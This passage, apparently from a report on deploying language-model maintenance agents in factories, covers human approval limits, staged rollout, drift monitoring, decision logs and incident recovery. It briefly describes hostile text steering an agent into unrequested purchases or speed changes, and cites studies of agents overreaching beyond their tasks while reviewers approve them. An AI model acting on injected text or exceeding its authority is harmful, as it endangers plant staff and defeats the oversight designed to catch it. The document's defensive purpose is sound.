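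A plant can limit the harm from hostile text by splitting the work. One model reads the free text but cannot act. It returns only a few fixed fields, such as a pump number and a failure code from an approved list, and a separate program uses them to prepare the work order. Hostile text could still cause a wrong code, but it could not add a purchase or a speed change, because there is no field for either. The wrong code would then go through the same checks on permitted actions as any other mistake.

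The tools an agent uses need the same care, because a tool from outside the company can carry faulty or malicious code, and a persuasive description can lead an agent to choose it over a better one. The agencies advise an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks. They also want plants to prepare for someone taking over an agent. For the pump, staff should be able to cancel the agent's credentials at once while the ordinary controller keeps the water flowing, then review every work order, postponement and setting the agent changed since they last knew the agent was sound.

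## What human approval can and cannot catch

Several limits on the pump's agent depend on a person. A planner approves any repair that stops the line, and a safety engineer decides whether a test of the heater interlock can wait. These checks protect the plant only if the person notices a bad proposal and refuses it, and in experiments people often fail to.

### Before, during and after an action

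People can check an agent's work before, during or after each action. With prior approval, the agent does not act until the planner accepts the work order. Under supervision, the agent acts on its own while an operator watches and can stop it, for example by taking back control of the pump's speed. In a later review, an engineer reads through last month's decisions, which is too late to stop a wrong repair but can prevent the agent from repeating it.

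| What the person needs | Approval before action | Supervision with power to stop | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check the evidence before the proposal expires | Enough to notice and act before harm occurs | Hours or days, but before the error spreads |
| Information | The evidence, and what will happen after a yes or a no | Live readings that do not pass through the agent | A full log, and what technicians found on site |
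| Competence | Able to make the decision without the agent | Able to run the equipment by hand | Able to tell a bad decision from bad luck |
| Authority | May refuse without a penalty for the delay | May stop the line without asking | May restrict or switch off the agent |

Formal authority to stop the line may not be enough, because a planner whose bonus depends on uptime has a good reason not to use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) therefore recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should also approve it.

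Approval also cannot catch a real alarm that the agent dismissed as noise, because the planner receives no proposal to refuse. An engineer can find such cases only by checking some of the dismissed alarms.

### The load on the reviewer

A planner who receives 300 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, taking no breaks. In that time the planner has to look at the vibration trend, read the pump's recent history, check the spare part and decide.

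Control rooms have faced a similar problem with alarms for decades. Two widely used documents set targets for the number of alarms: the American standard ISA-18.2, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The table takes its limits from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on both.

| Alarms or proposals for one operator | Per ten minutes | Per eight-hour shift |
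|---|---|---|
| Target | about 1 | about 48 |
| Sub-optimal | about 2 | about 96 |
| The planner's proposals | 6.25 | 300 |
| Alarm flood | more than 10 | more than 480 |

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, and the planner gets three times as many proposals. If proposals arrived at random, they would also exceed the flood rate in two or three of the shift's 48 ten-minute periods.

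The comparison is not exact, because the target allows ten minutes per alarm for an operator to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover, while a planner only has to decide. The limits also come from large process plants with central control rooms. A better test is how long a proper check takes. If each check takes five minutes, 300 proposals take 25 hours, so one planner cannot check them all.

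False alarms make the load worse. When a stable plant produces too many alarms, operators stop believing them and habitually ignore them, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* links poor alarm management to the accidents at the Texas City refinery, Buncefield and Milford Haven. An accurate agent can lead planners to approve proposals out of habit, because if 98 of every 100 are sound, a planner who always approves will nearly always be right.

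Prioritising alarms helps when there are many of them. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. When the reactor was at risk of overheating and set off a flood of alarms, people with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those without, but set the cooling less accurately. In two scenarios with few alarms, there was no detectable difference in error rates.

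### Inspectors who overruled a good model

Some of the best evidence from a factory concerns inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested a full shift of workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker judged 200 product images within 35 minutes, for 9,600 judgements in all. Some saw only the AI's quality score, from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). The others also saw a heatmap marking where the AI located the defect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good products passed and the share of defective ones rejected.

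| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective products caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI was right more than nine times in ten, so these workers made several times as many errors by rejecting correct verdicts as by accepting wrong ones. Giving good advice too little weight is called underreliance.

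Workers may also reject an agent's recommendations because they worry about how relying on it looks. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when someone evaluating them could see how much they relied on the AI. A plant that logs every agreement with the agent may therefore get more refusals, but not necessarily better ones.

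The inspectors had the advantage of seeing the product, whereas a maintenance planner who reads "replace bearing" sees only what the agent reported.

### Reviewers who approved what they should have refused

Programmers who work with coding agents are in a position closer to the planner's. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission for each command. Partway through, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

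An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 943. Anthropic was promoting the automated check. Its testers had no project of their own to protect, so a planner responsible for a real pump would probably be more careful, but the decline over a session is still a concern for any plant that sends one person hundreds of requests.

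In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that were less visible than the dangerous command, so reviewers had to look for them. They had 36 programmers use a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned that those tests covered only the basics. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A maintenance work order can likewise pass every fixed check and still be based on a wrong diagnosis.

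Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the gap does not prove that slower review catches more defects. Competence also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

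Reviewers' sense of control, like their confidence, is a poor guide to how well they catch an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones, yet reported a high degree of control. Not all of these approvals were careless, since 88% allowed a harmless call to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

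Outside the laboratory, people often turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do.

### When people and AI do better together

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The team found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Kim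 found a similar shortfall in language models that receive advice from a fault classifier.

The averages cover very different tasks, so they cannot predict the result at a particular plant. But they show why a supplier's claim that technicians perform better with an agent is incomplete. The agent alone, or a simple classifier, might have done better than the technicians and the agent together.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that people and AI working together tend to outperform either alone when the people start out better than the AI, but often do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. The newer analysis found that people gain most from AI when it is better than they are at the task. Both findings can be true, because a weak inspector using a strong model may improve greatly and still do worse than the model alone.

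In the newer analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was also associated with better results, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the two working alone. For the pump, the classifier could analyze the vibration while the technician examines the coupling, instead of both judging the same signal. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these associations do not prove causation. A plant can run its own comparison by giving 100 past faults to technicians alone, to the agent alone and to technicians with the agent.

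### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the evidence and asking for their own view before they see the agent's, because people tend to settle on the first answer they see. This also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought independently. It takes longer, because the planner has to diagnose the fault instead of just checking a diagnosis. The extra time is reasonable for a $20,000 repair but impossible for a decision that comes up 300 times a shift.

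Confidence scores are easier to produce, but they don't show an inspector where to look, and the Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the AI that generated it.

Explanations have a mixed record. The heatmaps at Siemens reduced both kinds of error, and workers took about five seconds per image with or without them. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without them. In another study of visual inspection, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right but had no effect or made it worse when the AI was wrong.

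A heatmap helps most when the person can immediately check the spot it marks. They can't check an agent's fluent paragraph about bearing wear that way, so the approval screen should instead show the vibration trend, the last repair and any reading that contradicts the diagnosis. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether the action can be undone.

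Another remedy is to send people fewer proposals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer. Suppose 20 of the 300 proposals are serious and get 12 minutes each. The other 280 stay within fixed limits and go ahead, and the planner later checks 14 of them at random for five minutes each. The reviews and checks take 310 minutes in total, which fits into the shift.

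Random checks measure errors more than they prevent them. If 2% of the 280 are wrong, the agent makes five or six errors per shift, and the planner will find one about every four shifts. This approach therefore suits only actions whose errors the plant can tolerate.

Fewer requests do not guarantee more careful decisions either. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight routine actions and referred only the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People still approved those seven 46.1% of the time. In another version, people wrote standing rules in advance, but they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. They let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. Engineers in a plant should therefore settle as many cases as possible with firm permissions and prohibitions.

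Reviewers may catch more problems when an agent presents a whole job for approval rather than one step at a time. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than danger, but a maintenance planner can judge a repair more easily from one page with the diagnosis, part and date than from five separate requests.

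A plant can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding a few proposals with known faults and making sure that none can take effect. The calculation for an agent's failure-free trials applies here too. A reviewer who catches 29 of these test proposals in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above 90%. If one in every 50 proposals is a test, 29 tests would take about five shifts.

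Planted errors may also sharpen attention, but apparently not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the drop suggests that one training day a year is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation or retraining for people who miss planted errors. They warn that such tests are a form of surveillance that managers could misuse to rate staff.

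For irreversible actions, plants often want a second reviewer. If each person independently catches 60% of bad proposals, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, together they catch about 25%, so a second signature adds little when neither person looks closely. To stay independent, the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first decision and, if possible, use different evidence, such as a handheld measurement at the pump. Asking another AI may not provide that independence. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a student who consulted a second model about a software problem kept getting answers similar to the first model's.

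### Practice, and knowledge nobody wrote down

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could do the job without the agent, but using the agent can erode that ability. Mitchell and colleagues credit the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge with describing this problem in 1983, when she called it an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. If an agent takes over 95% of the 200 faults a technician used to diagnose each year, the technician is left with ten, which are probably the hardest.

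Programmers who use agents every day describe this loss. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Another called it a trade-off, because people who avoid the tools fall behind those who use them. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, software students who no longer understood their own code relied even more on AI to repair it. These interviews with small groups do not measure how fast skill declines or whether technicians lose it in the same way. Planners who only read screens may have none of the contact with the machine that technicians still get from carrying out repairs.

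CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate see human involvement partly as training, because people who take part in routine decisions are better prepared for an emergency. Clicking "approve" gives them little practice. A plant could have technicians diagnose one fault in ten before they see the agent's answer. This would keep their skills in use and show how often they and the agent are right.

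Technicians also know things that no database contains. They may know that a certain pump always rattles when the supply tank is low, or that a gauge reads high after cleaning. This is often how they spot a wrong proposal. At Siemens, 73% of the workers with heatmaps outperformed the AI, so workers' judgement could still improve on good inspection software. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate also say that developers need operators' expertise to understand unusual equipment and rare safety problems.

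A screen with only "approve" and "reject" gives technicians no way to add this knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon system that can hand an action back to a person, who changes the details or adds context before it runs. In a plant, the technician could replace "bearing wear" with "low tank level" and give the reason. Technicians will be more willing to share what they know if it improves the agent's diagnoses than if managers use it to justify cutting jobs.

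### Safeguard or signature

There are strong arguments that human approval is indispensable. People can recognise a situation that nobody foresaw, and they can inspect the pump in person. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and even Anthropic recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

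Critics reply that approval often shifts blame to the approver without reducing the danger. If the planner with 300 proposals accepts a bad one and a pump fails, the record will include the planner's name and the time of approval, but not the fact that a proper check would have taken five minutes and the planner had only 96 seconds. The company that set the workload can then describe the failure as human error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person who approves plans without meaningful review is not providing oversight.

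Which view is right depends largely on what share of bad proposals the reviewer catches. Suppose the agent makes 75,000 proposals a year, or 300 on each of 250 working days, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the 75 dangerous proposals lets through about 65, while one who catches 90% lets through seven or eight, but the approvals in the log would look the same for both.

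Human approval is therefore easiest to justify for a few serious decisions that a competent person has time to examine and freedom to refuse. Fixed limits and later checks are likely to work better for hundreds of small decisions. A plant that has never measured how many bad proposals its reviewers catch should give approval no credit in its safety calculations, just as it should give none to an untested interlock.

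## Watching the agent after it goes into service

Most of the error rates and catch rates in the earlier sections come from experiments. A plant needs to measure these rates for its own agent on its own machines, and to measure them again whenever the machines or the agent change. It can do this by expanding the agent's authority in stages and checking the outcome of each decision. But the agent's decisions often destroy the evidence that would show whether they were right.

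### Widening authority in stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that software meant to control equipment first pass tests on recorded data and in simulations, then run in shadow mode, then act within limits, and only then go into full use. A maintenance agent can go through much the same stages.

In replay, the agent diagnoses past alarms whose causes staff have since identified. Engineers have to remove everything that staff wrote after each alarm, because a work order that mentions a pitted bearing would reveal the cause. In shadow mode, the agent receives live alarms and logs what it would do, while staff make decisions without seeing its proposals. It then acts on equipment where mistakes have minor consequences, such as pumps with a backup, before it gets wider authority.

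The conditions below are examples for the pump agent. A plant should set its own before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for advancing | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Diagnoses 300 past alarms | No dangerous error, and at least 90% of real faults found | After a dangerous error, engineers repair the cause and use 300 new cases |
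| Shadow mode | Logs proposals for live alarms | Over three months and 200 alarms, it finds as many confirmed faults as staff, with no more false alarms | It misses a dangerous fault that staff found, or uses the wrong data in over 2% of cases |
| Limited action | Orders inspections of pumps with a standby | In 300 orders, none names the wrong pump, and technicians find a fault in at least 30% | Planners overrule more than 10 of 100 orders |
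| Wider authority | Orders inspections of all pumps | Each further permission starts again in shadow mode | The language model changes, or a drift check raises an alarm |

If an agent handles 300 cases without a dangerous error, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below about 1% (the rule of three). The conditions for going back need to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 10 overruled orders in a batch of 100. If planners normally overrule 5% of orders, only about 1% of batches will exceed the limit. If the rate rises to 15%, about 90% will.

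Shadow mode can expose faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed an average of 17 more cases per run in which an upgrade departed from its policy. It also revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying, which never appeared in isolation because it depended on live timing.

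*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, treats giving an agent more authority as a decision that operators can reverse and that depends on how the agent has used the authority it already had. Installing a more capable language model therefore gives a plant no reason to skip a stage of promotion.

### How aviation and railways did it

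Aviation regulators already phase in systems that use vibration to detect developing failures in helicopters. *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends an in-service trial covering at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. If the maker needs the trial to complete its evidence, EASA may grant only partial credit at first, so operators cannot yet drop every inspection the system is meant to replace.

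The agency's example targets include fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet and detection of every developing failure in the monitored parts. But if only three failures begin during the trial, the system could meet the detection target by finding all three and still have a true detection rate as low as 37%.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018) sets targets of detecting about 70% of the failure modes that occur in monitored parts and producing at most one alert leading to maintenance per 50 flight hours. It also warns operators not to raise thresholds so high that the system misses real failures.

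US railways have replaced some human inspection step by step. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program* (2018) describes a one-year test on about 1,348 miles of track, using cars that measure track geometry. BNSF kept its usual visual inspections of the main line for 60 days, then reduced them to once a week and later to twice a month. Each phase had a limit for a class of defects called "unprotected red tags". The limit fell from 6.95 per 100 miles to 5.0, 4.8 and finally 4.6, so the track had to improve as people inspected it less often. If BNSF missed a limit, it had to revise the programme.

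BNSF later reported that the cars had found 64,657 geometry defects, while manual inspections had found 4,796 over more than 30 times the distance, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. The cars exist to measure geometry, so this comparison doesn't show how well they replace people who also look for other defects. The regulator partly refused wider use in January 2021. It approved a five-year waiver in December 2025, according to Lassen (2025) in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections (updated)*.

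### Drift in the plant

An agent that passed every stage can still get worse because conditions change afterwards. The table gives typical causes, using the pump's normal vibration of 2.0 millimetres per second and an assumed alarm threshold of 2.6.

| Change | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A darker plastic | The inspection model rejects sound housings | Reinspect 50 rejects before and after the change |
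| A repaired pump | Normal vibration falls to 1.4, so a new fault that raises it to 2.3 causes no alarm | Record a new baseline after each repair |
| A replaced sensor that reads a fifth too low | A true 2.9 appears as 2.3 | Compare it with a handheld instrument on the first day |
| An updated language model | The agent refers fewer doubtful cases to planners | Rerun a fixed set of past cases |

The right response to a rising error rate depends on the cause. If a new plastic looks different, engineers should retrain the inspection model. If a sensor reads too low, retraining would teach the model to expect failures at false readings, and the errors would return as soon as someone fixed the sensor. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) distinguishes real drift, a change in the relationship that the model should learn, from corrupted data, which the model should not adapt to. Both can raise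 the error rate in the same way, so a technician should check the sensor before anyone retrains the model.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

It can take 30 days to learn whether a 30-day forecast was right. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate give an example of a check that works without waiting for the outcome. A maintenance model with read-only access to plant data recommends downtime for equipment. Other software applies statistical process control, the method behind control charts, to the predicted downtime and flags outliers. Staff follow the results on a live display, ideally within their usual operator screens.

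Suppose the model forecasts each day how much downtime a group of pumps will need over the next month. The forecasts average 40 hours with a standard deviation of 5, so the control limits, set three standard deviations from the average, are 25 and 55 hours. A forecast of 61 hours shows that something has changed, but the cause may be wear in the pumps rather than a fault in the model, so an engineer has to find the cause before blaming the model.

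Outlier limits also miss some problems. If the data feed freezes, the forecast may stay at exactly 40 hours, so the software should flag values that vary too little. As on the housing chart, a shift of one standard deviation takes 44 readings on average to show, or 44 days here. Weekly averages cut this to about 19 days. Both figures assume that the daily values vary independently, but successive forecasts share most of their data, so engineers should test the limits on past forecasts first.

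*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, developed at American Express, for models whose true outcomes arrive late. No method that uses only readings and forecasts can detect every kind of drift. If a supplier's new bearing breaks at a lower vibration than the old one, the readings and forecasts will look normal until the bearings start to fail.

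Testing the agent on a fixed set of past cases helps engineers distinguish changes in the agent from changes in the plant. They might give it the same 200 cases every week. If its answers change by more than chance would explain, the agent has changed. If its answers stay the same but its results on live alarms get worse, the cause is more likely in the machines, materials or sensors.

### Language models that change under the same name

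A provider can update a hosted language model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Requesting a dated version of a model may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated a May 2026 experiment in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o. A strong effect found in May was absent from all eight repeats, and the paper infers that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and the paper reports no confirmation from the provider. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database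 function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suspects a hidden change there too, but ordinary randomness could explain one failure.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions on a fixed set of cases:

D = cases in which the two versions choose different outcomes / all cases

An outcome here is a kind of action, such as drafting a work order, asking a planner or dismissing an alarm. Some disagreement between runs is normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different results in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

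A plant should therefore run the old version twice before it tests the new one. Suppose the two runs differ on 8 of 200 cases, and the new version differs from the old on 26. D is then 13%, compared with 4% from chance alone. Engineers should read all 26 cases, since some may be improvements. If the new version corrects 13 errors and makes 13 others, its accuracy is unchanged, but planners will face mistakes they have not learned to expect. Engineers should also score the content of the answers, because D stays at zero when both versions draft a work order, even if only one names the right bearing.

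*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that runs its full evaluation before every model change and at first sends only 1–5% of traffic to new versions of its agent. A plant has far fewer cases. At 50 alarms a day, a 5% share would take about four months to produce 300 decisions, so a plant may prefer to run the new version in shadow mode on every alarm.

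### How the agent's decisions hide its errors

These checks can detect a change, but judging whether the agent is right requires outcomes, and the agent's own decisions prevent many of them. Suppose an agent monitors 1,000 pumps, of which 50 would fail next month if nobody intervened. It flags 60, and the plant repairs them all. Thirty of those 60 would have failed without repair. Of the other 940 pumps, 20 fail.

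| | True figure | Figure if every repair counts as a failure prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 30 of 60 (50%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Failures caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

The plant sees only 60 repairs and 20 failures, and those counts would be the same whether all 60 warnings were right or none were.

Counting the repaired pumps as healthy is no better, because the records would show no failures among the pumps with warning signs and a 2.1% failure rate among the rest. A model trained on these records could learn that high vibration protects a pump. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) describes the underlying problem as censoring, because maintenance hides when the failure would have happened.

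Another error is to leave out machines that were replaced before they failed, which makes machine life look shorter than it is. Suppose ten new pumps start work together. Four fail after 6, 7, 8 and 9 months, and the plant replaces the other six after 10 months while they still run. The four that failed lasted 7.5 months on average, but the other six lasted at least 10. A plant that learns only from failures will therefore tend to replace machines too often, as *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains.

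That paper uses the standard Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each replaced machine as having survived until its replacement. For these ten pumps, it gives a 60% chance of lasting beyond 10 months. The method assumes that the replaced machines were no closer to failure than the others. That assumption is reasonable when a plant replaces all its pumps on one date, but not when an agent picks the ones that look worn.

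Wrongly rejected parts and wrongly accepted parts are both hard to detect in inspection. Once a rejected housing is scrapped, nobody learns whether it was sound, and the plant may never hear about a defective one that passed.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

Once a part has been replaced, a teardown is the most direct way to check whether the warning was justified. A technician opens each old bearing and grades the damage, preferably without knowing the agent's diagnosis. If 30 of 60 bearings are badly worn, about half the warnings were justified, though even a worn bearing might have lasted another year. Teardowns of flagged parts don't reveal damage that the system missed. EASA also wants makers to investigate parts that people found damaged when the monitoring system should have raised an alert.

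The results have to reach whoever maintains the model. The Civil Aviation Authority asks operators to report parts removed after in-service failures linked to vibration alerts, along with the vibration data and the name of the repair firm. The organisation responsible for the system then investigates and reports back. The authority added detailed reports on the condition of components to its guidance in 2012, after a recommendation from UK accident investigators.

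To check product inspection, a plant can re-inspect a random sample of the housings that passed. As with failure-free trials, finding no defects in 300 of them is still consistent with a defect rate as high as about 1%, which could mean 97 escaped defects a day on a line that passes 9,700 housings daily. In the earlier inspection example only 2 escaped, a rate of about 0.02%, and confirming that rate would take a defect-free sample of about 15,000. Random sampling can reveal that an inspection system has broken down, but it is an expensive way to show that the system works well.

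Engineers can get evidence faster by mixing housings they know are defective into production. If they add 60 and the system rejects all 60, it probably catches more than 95% of defects like those. It may still miss a new kind of defect, so the plant needs the random samples too. Each test housing should carry a code that stops it from being shipped.

Rejected housings are easy to check because the line has already separated them. Reinspecting 100 randomly chosen rejects would give the share that are actually sound to within about 9 percentage points. The second inspector should use a measurement or a functional test where possible, not the same image.

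Comparison groups give the best evidence about maintenance. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) describes randomly assigning similar machines to different levels of maintenance as ideal but hard to do in practice. A plant could leave 20 randomly chosen flagged pumps running under close watch, provided each has a standby. If 10 failed within the month, the true share of correct warnings would probably lie between 27% and 73%, so a useful estimate needs more pumps or several months.

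A plant should not test the agent by delaying repairs where a failure could hurt someone. It can instead inspect a random sample of the machines that the agent classifies as healthy. This adds inspections but delays no repairs, and it measures how often the agent misses faults, which teardowns cannot show.

### What a decision record should contain

When a decision turns out badly, engineers need records to reconstruct what the agent received and did. The trace audit of the welding study depended on such records, and Ajenifujah and colleagues recommend that agents in service log every tool call and the value it returned. A full record for the pump would contain the following.

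| Item | What to store | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, prompt, tools and permissions in use | Which other decisions came from the same setup? |
| Inputs | The alarm, request and readings as the agent received them | Was the sensor wrong, or the agent? |
| Tool calls | Every call in order, with its inputs, result and any error | Did the agent look up the right pump? |
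| Action | The proposal, the command sent and the reply | Did the work order match the proposal? |
| Approver | Name, time, the screen as displayed and any changes | What could the planner have known? |
| Outcome | The technician's finding, added later | Was the decision right? |

The plant should keep a separate copy of the readings the agent used, because someone may later correct the data in the historian. It should also store the model's outputs, because the model may give a different answer if the same input is run again, and the provider may have withdrawn it by then. An explanation the agent writes afterwards cannot replace the log, because it is newly generated and may not match what happened.

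Prompts should be managed as carefully as software. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a business system that links each prompt version to a cryptographic identifier, an approval and a deployment time. Changing even one word of the prompt produces a different identifier.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. The highest average input in the welding study was about 76,000 tokens per question, or roughly 300 kilobytes of text, much of it repeated. At that size, a plant logging 300 decisions a day would collect about 90 megabytes daily.

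Making the records agree with one another is harder. BMWED, a union of US track workers, objects that Union Pacific's records under the inspection waiver do not consistently match. It says some defects appear at places with no clearly documented inspection. The union has an interest in keeping visual inspections, but its objection is easy to test if the records are open. In a plant, putting the same decision number on the alarm, the log, the work order and the technician's report would make such gaps visible.

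### Stopping the agent, finding the damage and restoring authority

Suppose a technician finds a ruined bearing in a pump whose alarm the agent had dismissed as noise. Staff should first cancel the agent's credentials and switch to the fallback. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes monitoring alerts that can suspend an agent automatically, which helps at night. A planner should then review the work orders and postponements the agent has already entered, starting with postponed repairs and jobs due within hours.

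Next, engineers look for every machine and batch that the same fault could have affected. They start from the last good check, as with the warped housings. If the agent last passed its weekly test five working days ago and makes 300 decisions a day, up to 1,500 decisions are suspect. A daily test would reduce that to about 300. Engineers can use the decision records to narrow the list to cases with the same model version, tool or type of sensor. They check dismissed alarms first, because nobody has looked at those machines. If an inspection agent has failed, the plant should hold everything it has passed since its last successful check and find out what has already shipped.

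Before restoring the agent, engineers should correct the underlying fault, which can easily remain after they correct the case that failed. They should add that case to the fixed test set and also try new cases of the same kind. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to shadow mode after a rise in unsupported actions, until replay and limited use have produced new evidence. The plant can then restore one permission at a time.

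Rolling back to an earlier version is quicker, but it does not always work. In the *Governed Capability Evolution* experiments, rollback succeeded in about 78% of attempts when sensor noise caused the problem. A plant should rehearse the rollback and keep a manual procedure ready in case it fails.

### Documented incidents

No public investigation appears to have traced an industrial accident to a language-model agent that handled maintenance or inspection. The absence of such findings is weak evidence of safety, because few plants let agents act alone and companies seldom publish near misses. A breakdown caused by an agent's decision to postpone maintenance may also look like an ordinary one unless someone checks the decision record.

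Some engineers expect this to change. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares putting agents in charge of faults in computer systems to automating a control system, and predicts serious incidents. This is an informed opinion, and it concerns software operations, not factories.

Automated track inspection has a longer public record, although it does not use language-model agents. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* cites an analysis by the railway industry's own research company, which found that main-line derailments caused by track faults fell from 11 to 3 a year on the test routes of six railways. None of the three came from defects that the automated system was meant to find. Two happened while people still inspected the track twice a week, and one while the test was inactive.

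These figures give no sign that reduced visual inspection caused a derailment, but they come from an interested party and are only a before-and-after comparison. They also show why investigators should record every accident on monitored equipment, including those outside the system's intended scope. If an agent monitors only a pump's bearings, a burst seal does not count as its error, but plant managers still need to know whether technicians stopped checking the seal because they thought the agent was monitoring the whole pump.

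## What the law requires and who answers for a wrong decision

Decision records can show what an agent read and did before an accident. The law determines whether the plant was allowed to let the agent decide, and who pays if the decision was wrong.

In the European Union, the starting point is the AI Act, a general law that imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" AI systems and light ones for most others. A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, and build in logging and human oversight. A deployer, the company that uses the system, must tell workers about it and assign competent people to oversee it. Almost none of these duties apply to an ordinary agent, one that is not high-risk, but the plant must still take measures to help its staff understand AI.

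### When an agent counts as a safety component

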